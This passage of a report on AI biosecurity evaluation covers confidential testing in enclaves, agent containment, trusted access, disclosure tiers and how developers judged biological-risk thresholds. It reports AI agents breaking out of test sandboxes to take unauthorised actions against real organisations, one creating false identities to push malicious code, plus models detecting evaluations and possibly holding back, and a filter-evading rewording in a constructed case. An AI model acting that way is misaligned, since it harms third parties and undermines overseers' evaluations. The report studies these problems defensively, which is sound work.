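2. The enclave loads the program, and the processor issues a signed fingerprint of it. Each side checks that the fingerprint matches the program they agreed on.
3. The developer encrypts the rule, and the tester encrypts the questions and the key, so that only the enclave can open them.
4. The enclave calculates 7, 11 and 21, compares them with the key, and reports two out of three.
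5. The enclave erases its memory.

The enclave keeps the rule from the tester and the questions from the developer. But because it releases only scores, neither side can see that the third "error" was a mistake in the answer key. As with deletion after scoring, the tester should first check the key and the automated grader on harmless questions. The enclave is poorly suited to open-ended answers that a human expert must grade.

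Repeated runs can also leak secrets. A developer could submit a fake model that always answers 7 and infer from a score of one out of three that 7 is in the key. A tester could submit a single question with different keys until the score revealed the model's answer. Both sides should therefore finalize their files in advance and limit the number of runs. Hardware can leak secrets too. Hurel and colleagues rate as medium the risk that someone with access to the computing infrastructure steals a model through a side channel, meaning clues such as timing or power use.

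### Agents that can reach the outside world

An agent with internet access can act on its answers, so keeping the questions and answers secure is no longer enough. On 30 July 2026 Anthropic disclosed isolation failures in its cybersecurity tests. The Indian Express reported that the company had reviewed more than 141,000 runs and found three instances in which its models reached the internet from third-party test environments and gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems. Anthropic blamed misconfigured environments and paused the evaluations while it added safeguards.

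Three instances in 141,000 runs is about one in 47,000. That average offers little reassurance, because one wrong setting can expose every run in the same environment. These were also tests of agents' ability to break into computers, so the rate is a very poor guide to how often a biology agent would get out of its test environment. The failure of isolation is still relevant, because a misconfigured biology test could let an agent contact a real DNA supplier or upload a hazardous answer to a public site, even if nobody had asked it to break into anything.

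AISI had its own incident during a cyber test, when agents running on Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took unauthorised actions directed at real people and organisations. One created false online identities while trying, unsuccessfully, to persuade a human to approve malicious code on a live website. According to IT Brief UK, AISI contained the incident in about an hour and stopped related evaluations. It is now restricting internet access, adding monitoring that can stop an agent in real time, and reviewing its test designs so that containment does not depend on the model's restraint. In an update on 1 October, AISI described recent security changes and acknowledged that work remained.

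A test involving purchases or laboratory services therefore needs simulated suppliers. The tester can build a website inside the isolated environment, with an invented catalogue, an order form, questions about the customer's identity and prewritten replies from sales staff. The agent gets a payment card that no bank will accept. If the agent tries a real company's address, the network returns an error or redirects it to the simulated site.

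Before the model starts, and again whenever someone changes a setting, the team should run a harmless program that tries to reach an outside address the team controls. The simulated supplier should not copy a real company's screening software, because any gap an agent found in the copy would also exist in the original. Any sequence in an order file needs the same protection as a written answer.

An agent that recognises the supplier as fake may behave differently from one that thinks the purchase is real, so its refusal in a test does not show that it would refuse a real purchase. AISI studies whether models notice that they are being tested. In April 2026 it reported that an agent in its sandbox, an isolated test environment, had identified the institute by name, inferred who one of its operators was and reconstructed part of its research history, despite countermeasures. Testers should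 remove clues that reveal the simulation and check the agent's notes for signs of suspicion.

### Trusted access for biologists

Restrictions that protect the public also affect scientists with legitimate reasons to ask dual-use questions. The Irish Times reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind monitor account behaviour and have trusted-access programmes, which vet users before giving them advanced capabilities. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, expects the sciences to need such programmes. He suggests building on the protocols that pharmaceutical companies already use for dangerous biological material. Esvelt would have the industry withhold a wider range of biological information from everyone except approved users.

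This could help with BioTIER's middle set of questions, which its designers think could be answered for verified researchers but should not be answered for the general public. A programme could confirm a biologist's identity, employer and area of work, then permit questions in that area while still blocking the most dangerous topics. As with advance vetting of testers, scientists who are unaffiliated, or who work at small institutes abroad that the developer does not know, could find it hard to qualify.

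The main objection to vetting is that it selects people with the skill to use what they learn. Gustavo Palacios, a virus expert at Mount Sinai in New York, doubted in The New York Times that an amateur could build a virus, but he was concerned about experienced people using AI. A credential check cannot establish a person's intentions, and someone else may steal an approved user's account. Programmes therefore need to keep monitoring users after approving them. They should also revoke access when a project ends, just as a tester's access would expire.

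An academic who wants to run a capability test on an unsafeguarded model needs a separate agreement, even if they already have a trusted-access account. The agreement must cover the questions, the answers and how to report urgent findings. The model available through a trusted-access account may refuse less often, but its remaining safeguards still hide part of its capability, and the account's terms may forbid probing them.

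Controlled access also achieves less if people can get an equivalent tool elsewhere. In October 2026 AISI published a test of whether coding agents can rebuild biological AI tools from limited information, since a successful copy would bypass the vetting. AISI also studied removing hazardous material from the training data of openly downloadable protein models, which have no accounts to vet. Filtering was effective and selective, but further training could undo it.

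## Deciding what to publish and who may see the rest

Once a tester has secured a model's answers, the public still needs to know something about the result. The tester can leave dangerous details out of the report, but some people have good reason to see them, so somebody has to decide who those people are and how to reach them. Biologists have faced this problem twice in recent years and handled it much better the second time.

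### Two precedents from biology

In 2011 two teams created versions of H5N1 bird flu that could pass through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do. Natural H5N1 had killed more than half of the people known to have caught it, but it rarely spread from person to person. Ron Fouchier, who led the team at Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam, sent his paper to *Science*. Yoshihiro Kawaoka, who led the team at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, sent his to *Nature*.

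In December 2011 the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, which advises the US government, recommended that the journals publish the conclusions without the details someone would need to repeat the work. *Science* wanted an assurance that responsible scientists could still obtain those details. Nobody managed to set up a system for sharing them, partly because of export controls and freedom of information law.

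A World Health Organization meeting in February 2012 favoured full publication after a delay. In March the board reviewed revised manuscripts and changed its mind, unanimously for Kawaoka's paper and by 12 votes to 6 for Fouchier's. Meanwhile, the Dutch government made Fouchier obtain an export licence for his manuscript. Both papers had appeared in full by the end of June.

The proposed redaction also came late, after Fouchier had described his results at a conference in September 2011 and editors and referees had received the papers. An AI tester can avoid that mistake by deciding what to withhold before the test begins.

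Supporters of full publication argued that health agencies needed to know which mutations to look for in wild birds. That argument is much weaker when it applies to publishing a chatbot's answer to a hazardous question, because an agency may need to know that a model can give such an answer but seldom needs the answer itself.

The second case concerned proteins designed with AI. In October 2025 a Microsoft-led team including Bruce Wittmann and Eric Horvitz reported in *Science* that design software could rewrite the sequences of dangerous proteins so that DNA suppliers' screening programs often missed them. The team worked only on computers, and it helped the programs' makers improve them before publishing. The improved programs still missed about 3% of the designs most likely to work, so the design files remained useful to an attacker.

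Wittmann and colleagues gave the sensitive data and code to the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), a non-profit. Applicants tell IBBIS who they are, where they work and what they want to do, and biosecurity experts review each request. The material is divided into tiers by hazard, and successful applicants sign an agreement before receiving it. The scheme also allows material to be released once it is no longer dangerous, and another organisation to take over if IBBIS closes. Microsoft gave IBBIS money to keep the scheme running.

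The H5N1 papers had lacked this kind of system. It also meant that the people who made the hazardous files no longer decided who could see them.

### The Frontier Model Forum's three tiers

The Frontier Model Forum's March 2025 brief applies similar thinking to tests of AI models. It sorts 18 kinds of information into three tiers.

| Tier | Who receives it | What it contains |
|---|---|---|
| Public | Anyone | Research question, biological field, general method, participants' backgrounds, models tested, example tasks, method of analysis, main findings, limitations, and full methods and results for public benchmarks |
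| Trusted network | Government agencies, other developers, trusted researchers, key vendors | Full threat models, detailed methods, detailed analysis, how testers enhanced the model |
| Private | The developer and others who need the information to reduce the risk | Specific vulnerabilities, training data that improved the model's biology scores, private question sets |

Information should move to a wider tier only when there is high confidence that it will not create a hazard, so if people disagree, the person who wants to publish has to make the case that it is safe.

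For eight of the 18 kinds, the tier can depend on the result. Suppose a developer tests whether a model can solve five difficulties in a dangerous process. If the model solves none, naming the model gives an attacker almost no help. If it solves one, an attacker who reads a report naming both the model and the difficulty learns which tool to use and what to ask.

The Forum's advice on naming models is not entirely consistent. It recommends naming a model that is already public so that outside security experts can help fix the problem, but it also advises against publishing which model was tested if the result reveals an exploitable weakness that could significantly increase biological risk. A tester can mostly follow both recommendations by naming the model and the general type of failure, and keeping the method private until the developer has fixed it. The Forum would also allow wider sharing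 after a set time, such as 12 months, though this delay offers little protection if people have already downloaded the model.

If developers publish details after reassuring results and only a risk level after alarming ones, the public record will make the tests look more reassuring than they are. Readers will also learn to treat a sudden lack of detail as a warning, which partly defeats the purpose of withholding the detail.

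A developer can reduce this problem by deciding in advance what it will disclose for each possible result. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), a proposal for documenting AI tests, asks evaluators how they deal with unreported results and suggests publishing a hash of any plan that has to stay private. Before the test, the developer would add a long random string to the plan, so that nobody could check guesses against the hash, and then publish the hash. Afterwards, a reviewer could check the plan and the string against it. A dishonest developer could publish hashes of several plans and later reveal only the one that suited the results, so a third party should register a single plan for each test.

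### Claims that a model cannot do something

Some experts told the Forum that every kind of information should be more open when a developer claims that a model lacks a capability, because a model that cannot perform a task is less useful to an attacker. Outsiders also need to check the claim, since it may justify releasing the model with fewer safeguards. A low score can result from poor prompts or tools as well as from a weak model.

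This argument supports openness about the model and how people tested it, but not about the biology. A list of the steps in an attack is just as useful to an attacker when the tested model failed every one of them, because another model, or next year's version, may succeed. The Forum says the tier of a full threat model may depend on the test result, but a low score is a poor reason to publish one.

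Experts also disagreed about how much to disclose about enhancements, the methods testers use to get the best performance from a model, such as additional training and software that lets the model use tools. According to the Frontier Model Forum, many experts wanted developers to disclose these methods publicly because a score is hard to interpret otherwise. But an attacker could copy a method that makes a model better at hazardous work, and the Forum did not find enough agreement to put enhancements in the public tier.

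The Forum's compromise is to publish the hours testers spent and their general approach, such as giving the model tools. Hours are a rough measure, because a skilled tester may achieve more in a day than an inexperienced one does in a month. But they would still let a reader distinguish an afternoon's work from a serious attempt, which matters most when the developer claims the model failed.

### What STREAM asks developers to report

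The Forum's tiers limit what developers should publish but don't show whether a report contains enough to be useful. *STREAM (ChemBio)*, published in August 2025, addresses that question for chemical and biological benchmarks. Its authors came from GovAI, METR, SecureBio, Stanford and elsewhere, and they consulted 23 experts, including some at AI companies.

STREAM has 28 criteria in six groups. They cover the threat a test relates to, how the team wrote and graded it, how testers drew out the model's abilities, how the model performed, what its performance is compared with, and how the developer interpreted the result. A report earns one point for each criterion it meets and half a point for each it partly meets. The information has to be in the report itself, so a developer gets no credit for a human comparison score that appears only in the benchmark's original paper.

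These points measure reporting, not the quality of the test or the safety of the model. A developer could score well by describing a bad test thoroughly, but the description would still help readers see that the test was bad.

The standard allows two ways to handle hazardous details, redaction and attestation. In a redacted sample question, the authors black out the pathogen, the characteristic to be changed and every step of the answer. A reader can still see roughly how long the hidden passages are, and that the question requires a long laboratory procedure and is of average difficulty for the test. With attestation, a developer may omit a sensitive detail without losing credit if it gives the detail to an independent body, such as a government institute, and prints that body's statement in the report.

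STREAM also asks developers to explain what a score would show. In another sample, a fictional developer has registered in advance that a score below 60%, the average for novices, would be strong evidence that its model lacks expert troubleshooting skill. A higher score would be only minor evidence that the model has it. Publishing the threshold for this rule-out test reveals nothing about biology.

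### What three reports left out

*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) applied STREAM to the reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro, which all came out in spring 2025, before the standard existed. Two analysts graded most of the evaluations separately, the group settled disagreements, and the companies could comment before the grades were final. All three graders had helped write STREAM, so they were applying their own idea of a good report.

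Of the 23 criteria counted in the comparison, 16 were fully or partly met by at least one report, but individual tests did much worse. The best-reported test in the o3 report met 11 of 20 applicable criteria at least partly, and the best in the Claude 4 report met 11 of 23. No test in the Gemini report met more than five of 19. The companies could therefore have improved their reporting a lot just by copying one another's practices.

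Some omissions changed what a reader would conclude. OpenAI reported that o3 and its predecessor o1 both scored 59% on the Virology Capabilities Test, which suggested no progress. But OpenAI had used an easier format with one correct choice per question. When SecureBio ran the full version, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%.

Google compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Gemini models. When Reed and colleagues added scores for human experts, Gemini was ahead of the experts on three tests and plausibly level with them on the other three. The comparison favors Gemini on the virology test, because the experts took it in the harder format. Anthropic described a private set of 33 questions on biological weapons but gave no example, so readers could not tell whether the questions tested memory or planning.

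None of the three reports included an example question, a full account of how testers drew out the model's abilities, or a statement of what evidence would have changed the developer's conclusion. The first two can involve hazardous or commercially valuable details, although redaction and attestation are meant to protect these. The third requires no hazardous content. Anthropic published thresholds for individual tests, but did not explain what combination of results would have led to a different judgement.

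Reed and colleagues chose these reports because they were among the most detailed at the time. Some other companies had published too little to compare, or nothing, so the industry was probably less open than these grades suggest.

### Whether the 2026 reports are better

No one appears to have published similar grades for 2026 reports, so the evidence on whether they are better is indirect. Reed and colleagues had the impression that reporting was becoming more detailed, but they did not measure it.

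The *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) is an encouraging example. It reports a new model's results on BioTIER, SecureBio's refusal benchmark, along with the number of prompts, the date of the benchmark version and the limits of what the test measures. Beam refused 64.6% of the hazardous prompts, the second-highest rate among 13 models, and answered 97.2% of the harmless ones.

The ranking shows how a report can be accurate and still give a flattering impression. When Marshall and colleagues tested 52 models that spring, at least 16 refused more than 64.6% of the hazardous prompts. Beam came second partly because of which 12 other models were in the comparison. The two sets of figures may not be fully comparable because providers change their filters, but readers of the later report would want to know about the earlier one. STREAM covers tests of capability rather than refusal,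 so this example cannot show that developers now follow the standard.

Reviewers for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), which grades companies as a whole, praised OpenAI's external testing and Anthropic's comparatively detailed safety framework, but asked Anthropic to replace qualitative thresholds with quantitative ones. This suggests readers may still struggle to tell what result would change Anthropic's decisions.

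Outside evaluators have made clearer progress. Developers' 2025 reports, including the one for Claude 4, gave scores for three tasks that SecureBio had designed. Liu and colleagues published the design and scoring of those tasks as ABC-Bench in June 2026, about a year after the Claude 4 report. SecureBio has also published its own reports on models it tested before release, including GPT-5.5, so readers no longer have to rely only on developers' summaries of those tests.

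### How three teams released their benchmarks

Teams that build benchmarks must also decide which questions to publish and who may see the rest. WMDP published its whole filtered set in 2024, but three teams that published benchmarks in 2026 withheld material.

| Benchmark | Published | Held back | Who can get the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| BioSecBench-Refusal | 2 of 107 tasks | The other 105 tasks | Not stated |
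| BioTIER | A list of all themes and nine sample prompts | The other prompts and the name of the theme models handled worst | AI developers and others who request it for legitimate model evaluation |
| ABC-Bench | The design and scoring of all three tasks | The prompt for the screening task | Not stated |

BioSecBench-Refusal is the most restricted, because a collection of its concealed hazards would be a guide to hiding dangerous work from a model. The two published tasks are enough to explain the design, but an outsider cannot judge from them whether the other 105 are fair. Wintermute and colleagues do not explain how a researcher could qualify to see the rest.

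BioTIER's approach lets others use the test. Beam's developers ran all 542 prompts, so restricted access need not stop a company from measuring its own model. SecureBio takes requests for the prompts from anyone planning a legitimate model evaluation, though Marshall and colleagues do not define "legitimate". They offer the data behind their results only to organisations with a record in AI safety research, which makes it harder for a new group to check them. Some of their sample prompts come from the hazardous sets and name the pathogen, which is more open than the Forum recommends. A question without an answer reveals much less than a protocol, but the samples would have illustrated the benchmark just as well with the name blacked out.

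Liu and colleagues acknowledge that publishing ABC-Bench creates an attention hazard. One of their reasons for publishing anyway is that the tasks test capabilities already described in public literature. That is true of the two routine tasks, but in their results they attribute the models' lower scores on the screening task to the lack of a published protocol. They were right to withhold the prompt, but they needed a different argument for describing the task. They have one, since developers already use the benchmark to test models before release.

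All three teams appear to decide for themselves who gets the restricted material. The IBBIS scheme is better in this respect, because a team benefits when its benchmark is widely used and may prefer not to help its critics. A small team could pass access requests to a body like IBBIS and keep control of the benchmark's content.

Evaluators keep questions private to limit hazard, but also because a model that sees them in training will later score too high. A developer that can be trusted with hazardous text may still be the worst party to give the answer key to. SecureBio therefore does not share the answers to its private tests with developers, and it reports only summary scores so that nobody can train a model for particular questions. It also withholds some tasks from all outsiders and compares a model's scores on those with its scores on the rest. A model that does much better on the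 shared tasks has probably seen them.

### The criticism that developers mark their own work

Rumman Chowdhury, who runs the evaluation non-profit Humane Intelligence, has criticised the standard practice in which "companies write their own tests and they grade themselves". Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations* reports her argument that this biases results and limits information sharing. Secrecy makes the problem worse, because a developer can cite an information hazard when its real reason for withholding a result is embarrassment.

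The 2025 reports support much of this criticism. OpenAI could have explained the effect of the easier format, and Google could have published the experts' scores, without revealing anything about a pathogen. Biosecurity therefore did not justify the omissions that misled readers most.

*The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) usefully distinguishes procedures from live test questions. Developers would have to disclose how difficult the questions are, who wrote them and for what pay, when they were last updated, and whether the team checked for leaks into training data. They would not necessarily have to disclose the questions themselves. In a post summarised by AISI, the Canadian AI Safety Institute similarly argues for maximum transparency about a test's purpose and method, but would let evaluators withhold hazardous datasets.

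Publishing test procedures does not let readers judge whether the private questions are good or whether the developer graded the answers fairly. The usual solution is an outside reviewer, who can see what the public cannot. The Frontier Model Forum's *Technical Report on Third Party Assessments* (2025) describes outside assessments as a way to confirm safety claims and add independence "where appropriate". If the developer decides when a review is appropriate, it can avoid one when it expects a bad result.

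The terms of the review therefore matter more than whether one took place. SecureBio chooses its own methods, asks for a version of the model without safeguards, and says publicly if it considers its access inadequate. Developers can read its reports before publication and ask it to remove confidential business information, but they cannot remove unfavourable results. When SecureBio redacts something, it tells readers whether the missing material affects its conclusions. This commitment goes further than California's rule, which requires developers to describe and justify each redaction.

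These terms address much of the criticism, but they depend on the developer's cooperation. A developer can refuse SecureBio's request for an unsafeguarded model. SecureBio discloses that it accepts money from some companies to cover testing costs, though never on condition of a particular result. Several AI companies also helped fund the development of BioTIER.

The small number of qualified reviewers is harder to deal with. SecureBio helped create the Virology Capabilities Test, ABC-Bench and BioTIER, its staff helped write the STREAM reporting standard, and it reviews developers' results. It may do all of this well, but a mistaken assumption about which skills matter could affect the tests, the standard and the reviews at once. A review by a government institute or by someone with a different scientific background would add more than a second review by SecureBio.

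Chowdhury's criticism is therefore right about secret procedures, but it is much weaker against secret questions if an outsider has read them, checked the grading and is free to disagree in public.

### A constructed study: eight items in three tiers

Suppose a developer tests whether a model without safeguards can troubleshoot one stage of a dangerous laboratory process. The developer writes 80 private questions and registers in advance that a score above the experts' average will trigger stricter safeguards. The experts average 35%. The model scores 52%, with a margin of error of 11 percentage points, so the developer applies the stricter safeguards. During testing, a tester finds a way to reword requests that gets past the filter on the finished product.

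| Item | Tier | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1. The research question and the decision it informed | Public | Readers need it to judge the test, and it can be stated in general terms |
| 2. The number and format of questions, and the graders' qualifications | Public | Contains no hazardous biology |
| 3. The model's score, the experts' score and the threshold | Public | Explains the decision without identifying a dangerous answer |
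| 4. One example question | Public, with the pathogen and technique removed | Shows the kind of skill tested |
| 5. The full threat model | Trusted network | Lists the steps of an attack |
| 6. The prompts and tools that raised the score | Trusted network | An attacker could reuse them |
| 7. The other questions, the answer key and the graded answers | Private | Contains answers that experts have confirmed |
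| 8. The rewording that defeats the filter | Private | An attacker could use it immediately |

Item 3 is the most likely to cause an argument. Publishing the figures, rather than only a "high risk" label, lets outsiders check whether the developer followed its own rule. A cautious colleague might object that attackers would learn from the score that the model is capable, but they would learn that anyway from the announcement of stricter safeguards. The developer should publish only the overall score, because scores for separate steps would show where the model is most useful.

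For item 6, the public report can state that testers spent 300 hours and gave the model a search tool and a program for analysing data. An outside reviewer can see the rest. The report can then say that the reviewer read all 80 questions, regraded 40 answers, agreed with 37 of the grades, and thought the testers had seriously tried to get the model's best performance, which would be much more useful to readers than "An independent expert reviewed our evaluation."

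Each member of the trusted network should receive only the items in the network's tier that it has a use for, under an agreement that forbids passing them on. For example, another developer could use the prompts and tools to improve its own tests, while a government agency might want the threat model.

The tester who finds item 8 should report it the same day to the team that maintains the filter. Once the team has fixed the problem and checked the fix, the developer can tell other companies, whose filters may have the same weakness. The developer can then mention in the public report that testers found a gap and the team closed it, without describing the wording.

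If the model had scored 15%, the developer might cite the result as evidence that the model does not need stricter safeguards. Outsiders would then most need to examine item 6, because poor prompts could explain the low score. In that case, the developer should publish much more about its methods, leaving out only prompts that contain hazardous biology. The decisions on items 5 and 7 would not change.

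## Deciding what a restricted test has shown

The developer in the constructed study had registered its threshold in advance, so a score of 52% was enough to trigger stricter safeguards. The score did not prove the model was dangerous, since a model can answer troubleshooting questions well and still be unable to guide someone through the whole process. Real developers have chosen safeguards on similarly incomplete evidence, and people disagree about whether they should have.

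### Why a failure is more informative than a pass

A stand-in task leaves out some of the obstacles in the dangerous task, so failing it is stronger evidence of safety than passing it is of danger.

Bayes' rule shows how large this asymmetry can be. If *D* means that the model could enable a novice to cause serious harm, then:

P(*D* | fail) = P(fail | *D*) × P(*D*) / P(fail)

The figures in this example are invented. Suppose an expert thinks, before the test, that a new model has a 30% chance of being dangerous in this sense. A dangerous model would pass the stand-in 95% of the time, and a safe one would pass 60% of the time. Out of 1,000 such models, 300 would be dangerous, and 15 of those would fail. Of the 700 safe models, 280 would fail. Of the 295 models that fail, 15 are dangerous, so a failure lowers the expert's estimate from 30% to about 5%. Of the 705 that pass, 285 are dangerous,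 so a pass raises the estimate only to about 40%.

| Invented case | Dangerous models that pass | Safe models that pass | Chance of danger after a failure | Chance of danger after a pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model tested at full strength | 95% | 60% | 5% | 40% |
| Poor prompts and tools | 50% | 30% | 23% | 42% |
| Test that is now too easy | 99% | 95% | 8% | 31% |

If poor prompts make dangerous models fail half the time, a failure lowers the estimated probability that a model is dangerous only from 30% to 23%. A developer that cites a low score as evidence of safety therefore has to show how hard its testers tried. If a test has become too easy, a failure would still be reassuring, but fewer than 4% of models fail, and a pass barely changes the estimate.

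Passing several tests adds less evidence than it appears to, because benchmarks often share a format and subject, and a model that passes one will tend to pass the next for the same reasons. Passing two tests like the one in the first row would raise the estimate to 52% if they were independent, but any such overlap makes the increase smaller.

A model may also score below its ability if it notices the test and holds back. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Anthropic's two newest models, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, said more often than any other recent Claude model that they suspected they were being evaluated. This makes a future low score harder to trust, though it is not evidence that either model underperformed in biology.

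### Epoch AI's examination of developers' tests

Ho and Berg (June 2025) compared the biological evaluations of eight AI developers in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, written for Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress. Automatically graded benchmarks made up about 40% of Anthropic's evaluations, 50% of OpenAI's and 80% of Google DeepMind's. Four of the eight (xAI, Mistral, Alibaba and DeepSeek) had released no information on whether they had run any biological evaluations.

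Ho and Berg ranked the Virology Capabilities Test well above LAB-Bench and WMDP because it targets practical knowledge relevant to producing animal pathogens. Part of LAB-Bench asks models to find errors that its designers inserted into public protocols. Those errors may not resemble real ones, and an attacker could look up the correct protocol. Many WMDP questions reminded Ho and Berg of a science quiz. They thought this might be because WMDP's designers wanted to help developers remove hazardous knowledge from models.

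Ho and Berg considered LAB-Bench and WMDP largely saturated, meaning that leading models score too close to the maximum for the tests to separate them. Anthropic had also called the Virology Capabilities Test saturated, because its model had beaten the experts' average of 22%. Ho and Berg thought this was probably a mistake, since the best score at the time was only 43.8%. Both sides were right, but about different uses of the test. A benchmark can measure progress until models approach full marks, but it can no longer rule out dangerous capabilities in new models once they all pass the threshold. In 2026 Mythos 5.1 scored 58% on an updated version, so the test can still measure improvement, but it has not been able to rule out dangerous capabilities in a leading model for more than a year.

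Ho and Berg found the remaining evaluations hard to interpret. In Anthropic's trial of plans for acquiring a weapon, for instance, the internet-only group scored 25% on average, and the threshold was fivefold uplift. Taken literally, that would require a score of 125%, and Anthropic had not stated the range of possible scores. They accepted that some secrecy was necessary, but disclosing the scoring range would not help an attacker.

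They also identified two gaps that better reporting could not fill. Written tests do not measure manual skill, and hardly any evaluation covered access to a suitable laboratory, which is expensive to set up and hard to acquire unnoticed. Active Site's trial has since addressed the first gap for novices, but it could not address the second because it supplied the laboratory. Ho and Berg had warned that such a study might overestimate uplift for this reason, but might also underestimate it because a real attacker could have more time and determination than a volunteer.

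Overall, they concluded that the tests did not provide strong evidence that language models could enable amateurs to build biological weapons, but did make the risk plausible. They therefore thought Anthropic was largely justified in strengthening its safeguards. Someone who wanted proof of danger could reach the opposite decision from the same evidence, so much of the disagreement is about who should bear the burden of proof.

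### Decisions about help for novices

The leading developers define similar levels of concern. The lower level applies to a model that could meaningfully help people with some scientific training and few resources, and the higher level applies to one that could help experts or well-funded groups.

In May 2025, Anthropic had to decide whether Claude Opus 4 had reached the lower level. According to a bibliographic summary of Anthropic's *System card* (2025), the evidence included trials with human participants, expert red-teaming, virology tasks and a test of getting past DNA screening. None of this established that the model met the definition. But Anthropic had been able to rule out the danger for every earlier model, and now it concluded that "clearly ruling out ASL-3 risks is not possible". Under the company's policy, that was enough for it to apply the stricter protections of AI Safety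 Level 3 (ASL-3) as a provisional precaution.

OpenAI took a similar step in July 2025 when it released ChatGPT agent, which could browse the web and carry out tasks on a computer. It treated the agent as "High" in biological and chemical capability, a level it defines as meaningful help for a novice in causing severe harm. The company acknowledged that it had no definitive evidence of such help and called the classification precautionary. It relied mainly on computer-based tests and experts' assessments. A month earlier, Ho and Berg had reviewed OpenAI's previous reports and found no stated threshold for any individual test, so outsiders could not calculate how close a model was to the "High" level.

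Marshall and colleagues report that OpenAI kept the "High" classification for GPT-5.5. A precautionary classification is hard to reverse. The obvious way is for a strong model to fail an easy test, which becomes less likely with each generation. The alternative is a large human trial that finds little uplift, but such trials take so long that their results apply to older models.

Google DeepMind sets an alert threshold below its Critical Capability Level, the point at which a model could give serious help, to warn the company before a model gets there. Marshall and colleagues report that Gemini 3 Pro reached the alert threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks but stayed below the critical level, and that the company added precautionary protections. They also report precautionary protections for Gemini 3.1 Pro, which the company placed below the critical level too.

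An alert threshold suits a rule-out test because a model's passing an easy test can trigger caution without anyone having to claim that the model is dangerous. The threshold's value depends on how far below the critical level the company sets it. The evidence behind it has come mostly from written tests. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, Google DeepMind reported four evaluations graded automatically and one graded by people. Those tests cannot show how much of the gap between the alert threshold and the critical level a novice with the model could close.

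### Anthropic's judgements in 2026

Anthropic has since renamed its levels. A model has CB-1 capabilities if it can significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds make or obtain, and then use, known chemical or biological weapons that could cause a catastrophe. It has CB-2 capabilities if it can replace the scarce specialists a well-resourced team would otherwise need to develop a new weapon.

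Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, dated 22 September, treats the model as CB-1 but not CB-2. The second judgement is based largely on a comparison with Mythos 5.1. Opus 5.5 differed only modestly from that model and still had several weaknesses that Anthropic considered disqualifying in it. Most of the detailed evidence is therefore in the Mythos 5.1 system card.

For CB-1, Anthropic tested Mythos 5.1 on two long virology tasks, where it scored 0.81 and 0.87. Anthropic regards a score above 0.80 as notable. The model did much worse on the DNA screening test, meeting every criterion for only one of ten pathogens. Anthropic plans to drop that test because its grading can reject valid designs and accept ones that would not work. Anthropic concluded that the model's capabilities "may cross" the threshold and kept the protections it had already applied to earlier models. With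 those protections in place, a firmer answer would have changed little, and Anthropic says it may spend less time discussing a threshold in such cases. That reduces hazardous testing but leaves outsiders with less evidence about how fast the danger is growing.

For CB-2, experts in red-team exercises rated the model's help from 0 to 4, where 4 means insights comparable to those of a world-leading expert. They generally used an earlier version without safeguards because refusals had lowered scores. The biologists' median rating was 2. Two chemists judged the model comparable to a knowledgeable expert, a third gave it 0, and nobody in either field gave it a 4. The reviewers found calculations that were off by an order of magnitude, doses that turned out to be guesses, and few new ideas. The model also tended to dismiss practical obstacles until someone challenged it, so people with less expertise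 were more likely to carry its mistakes forward.

Anthropic's reasoning from this evidence is broadly sound. Developing a new weapon requires good judgement at many stages, so a serious weakness at one stage can mean that a model could not replace a specialist, even if it excels at the others. This holds only if better prompts or a competent user could not overcome the weakness.

In one exercise that complicates the verdict, five biologists, each paired with an expert in using language models, had 16 hours to devise a way of protecting a crop against a hypothetical engineered disease. The graders could not reliably distinguish the work of plant disease specialists from that of general microbiologists, and the best generalist team outscored one of the specialist teams on every measure. Anthropic agreed with the organisers that the generalists had largely overcome their lack of expertise. But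 every team had access to the model, so the exercise could not measure uplift. Matching a specialist on a crop defence problem is also a lower standard than replacing one of the few people who could design a weapon.

*Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, a critique posted on the forum LessWrong, agrees with Anthropic's conclusion about CB-2 but finds the support thin. Fewer than ten experts may have taken part, and only three assessed chemistry. The critique estimates that in an automated test of designing RNA sequences, the human comparison group had two to ten times the model's resources, so the model's score may be too low. Anthropic had also disclosed no outside assessment of this model's chemical and biological risks, although it had given outsiders a similar version to test for other dangers. The lack of a disclosed outside assessment is the most important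 criticism, because expert ratings that range from 0 to 3 depend heavily on who does the rating.

The wording of the threshold also matters. ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, an automated summary of changes to Anthropic's policy, reports that CB-2 used to concern help for "moderately resourced expert-backed teams" and now requires a model to substitute for world-leading specialists. Anthropic called this a clarification, but its *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists it as an updated threshold. In June the company had judged that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers but did not cross CB-2. That level of help would arguably have met the old wording. A company may have good reasons to define a threshold more precisely, but if it does so between two models, it should publish its verdict on the newer one under both definitions.

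The verdict had less practical effect than might be expected from the argument over it. Anthropic judged that neither Mythos 5.1 nor Opus 5.5 had CB-2 capabilities, but it still gave both models the expanded protections against dual-use biology that it had introduced for Mythos 5 and its public version, Fable 5. This fits a policy change the company made in February 2026. According to *Section 2*, an online summary of Anthropic's Mythos Preview evaluations, the new policy puts less emphasis on whether a model has crossed a threshold and more on overall risk.

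Anthropic published its next system card with Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, and again decided that its model had not reached CB-2. In a new exercise, graders estimated that reproducing the teams' work without the model would have taken 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Opus 5.5, but no team's report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. The blogger thezvi agreed with the decision in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* and asked what higher number would have changed it. Without an answer, nobody outside the company can tell how close 15 days is to the threshold.

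### Whether to act on precaution

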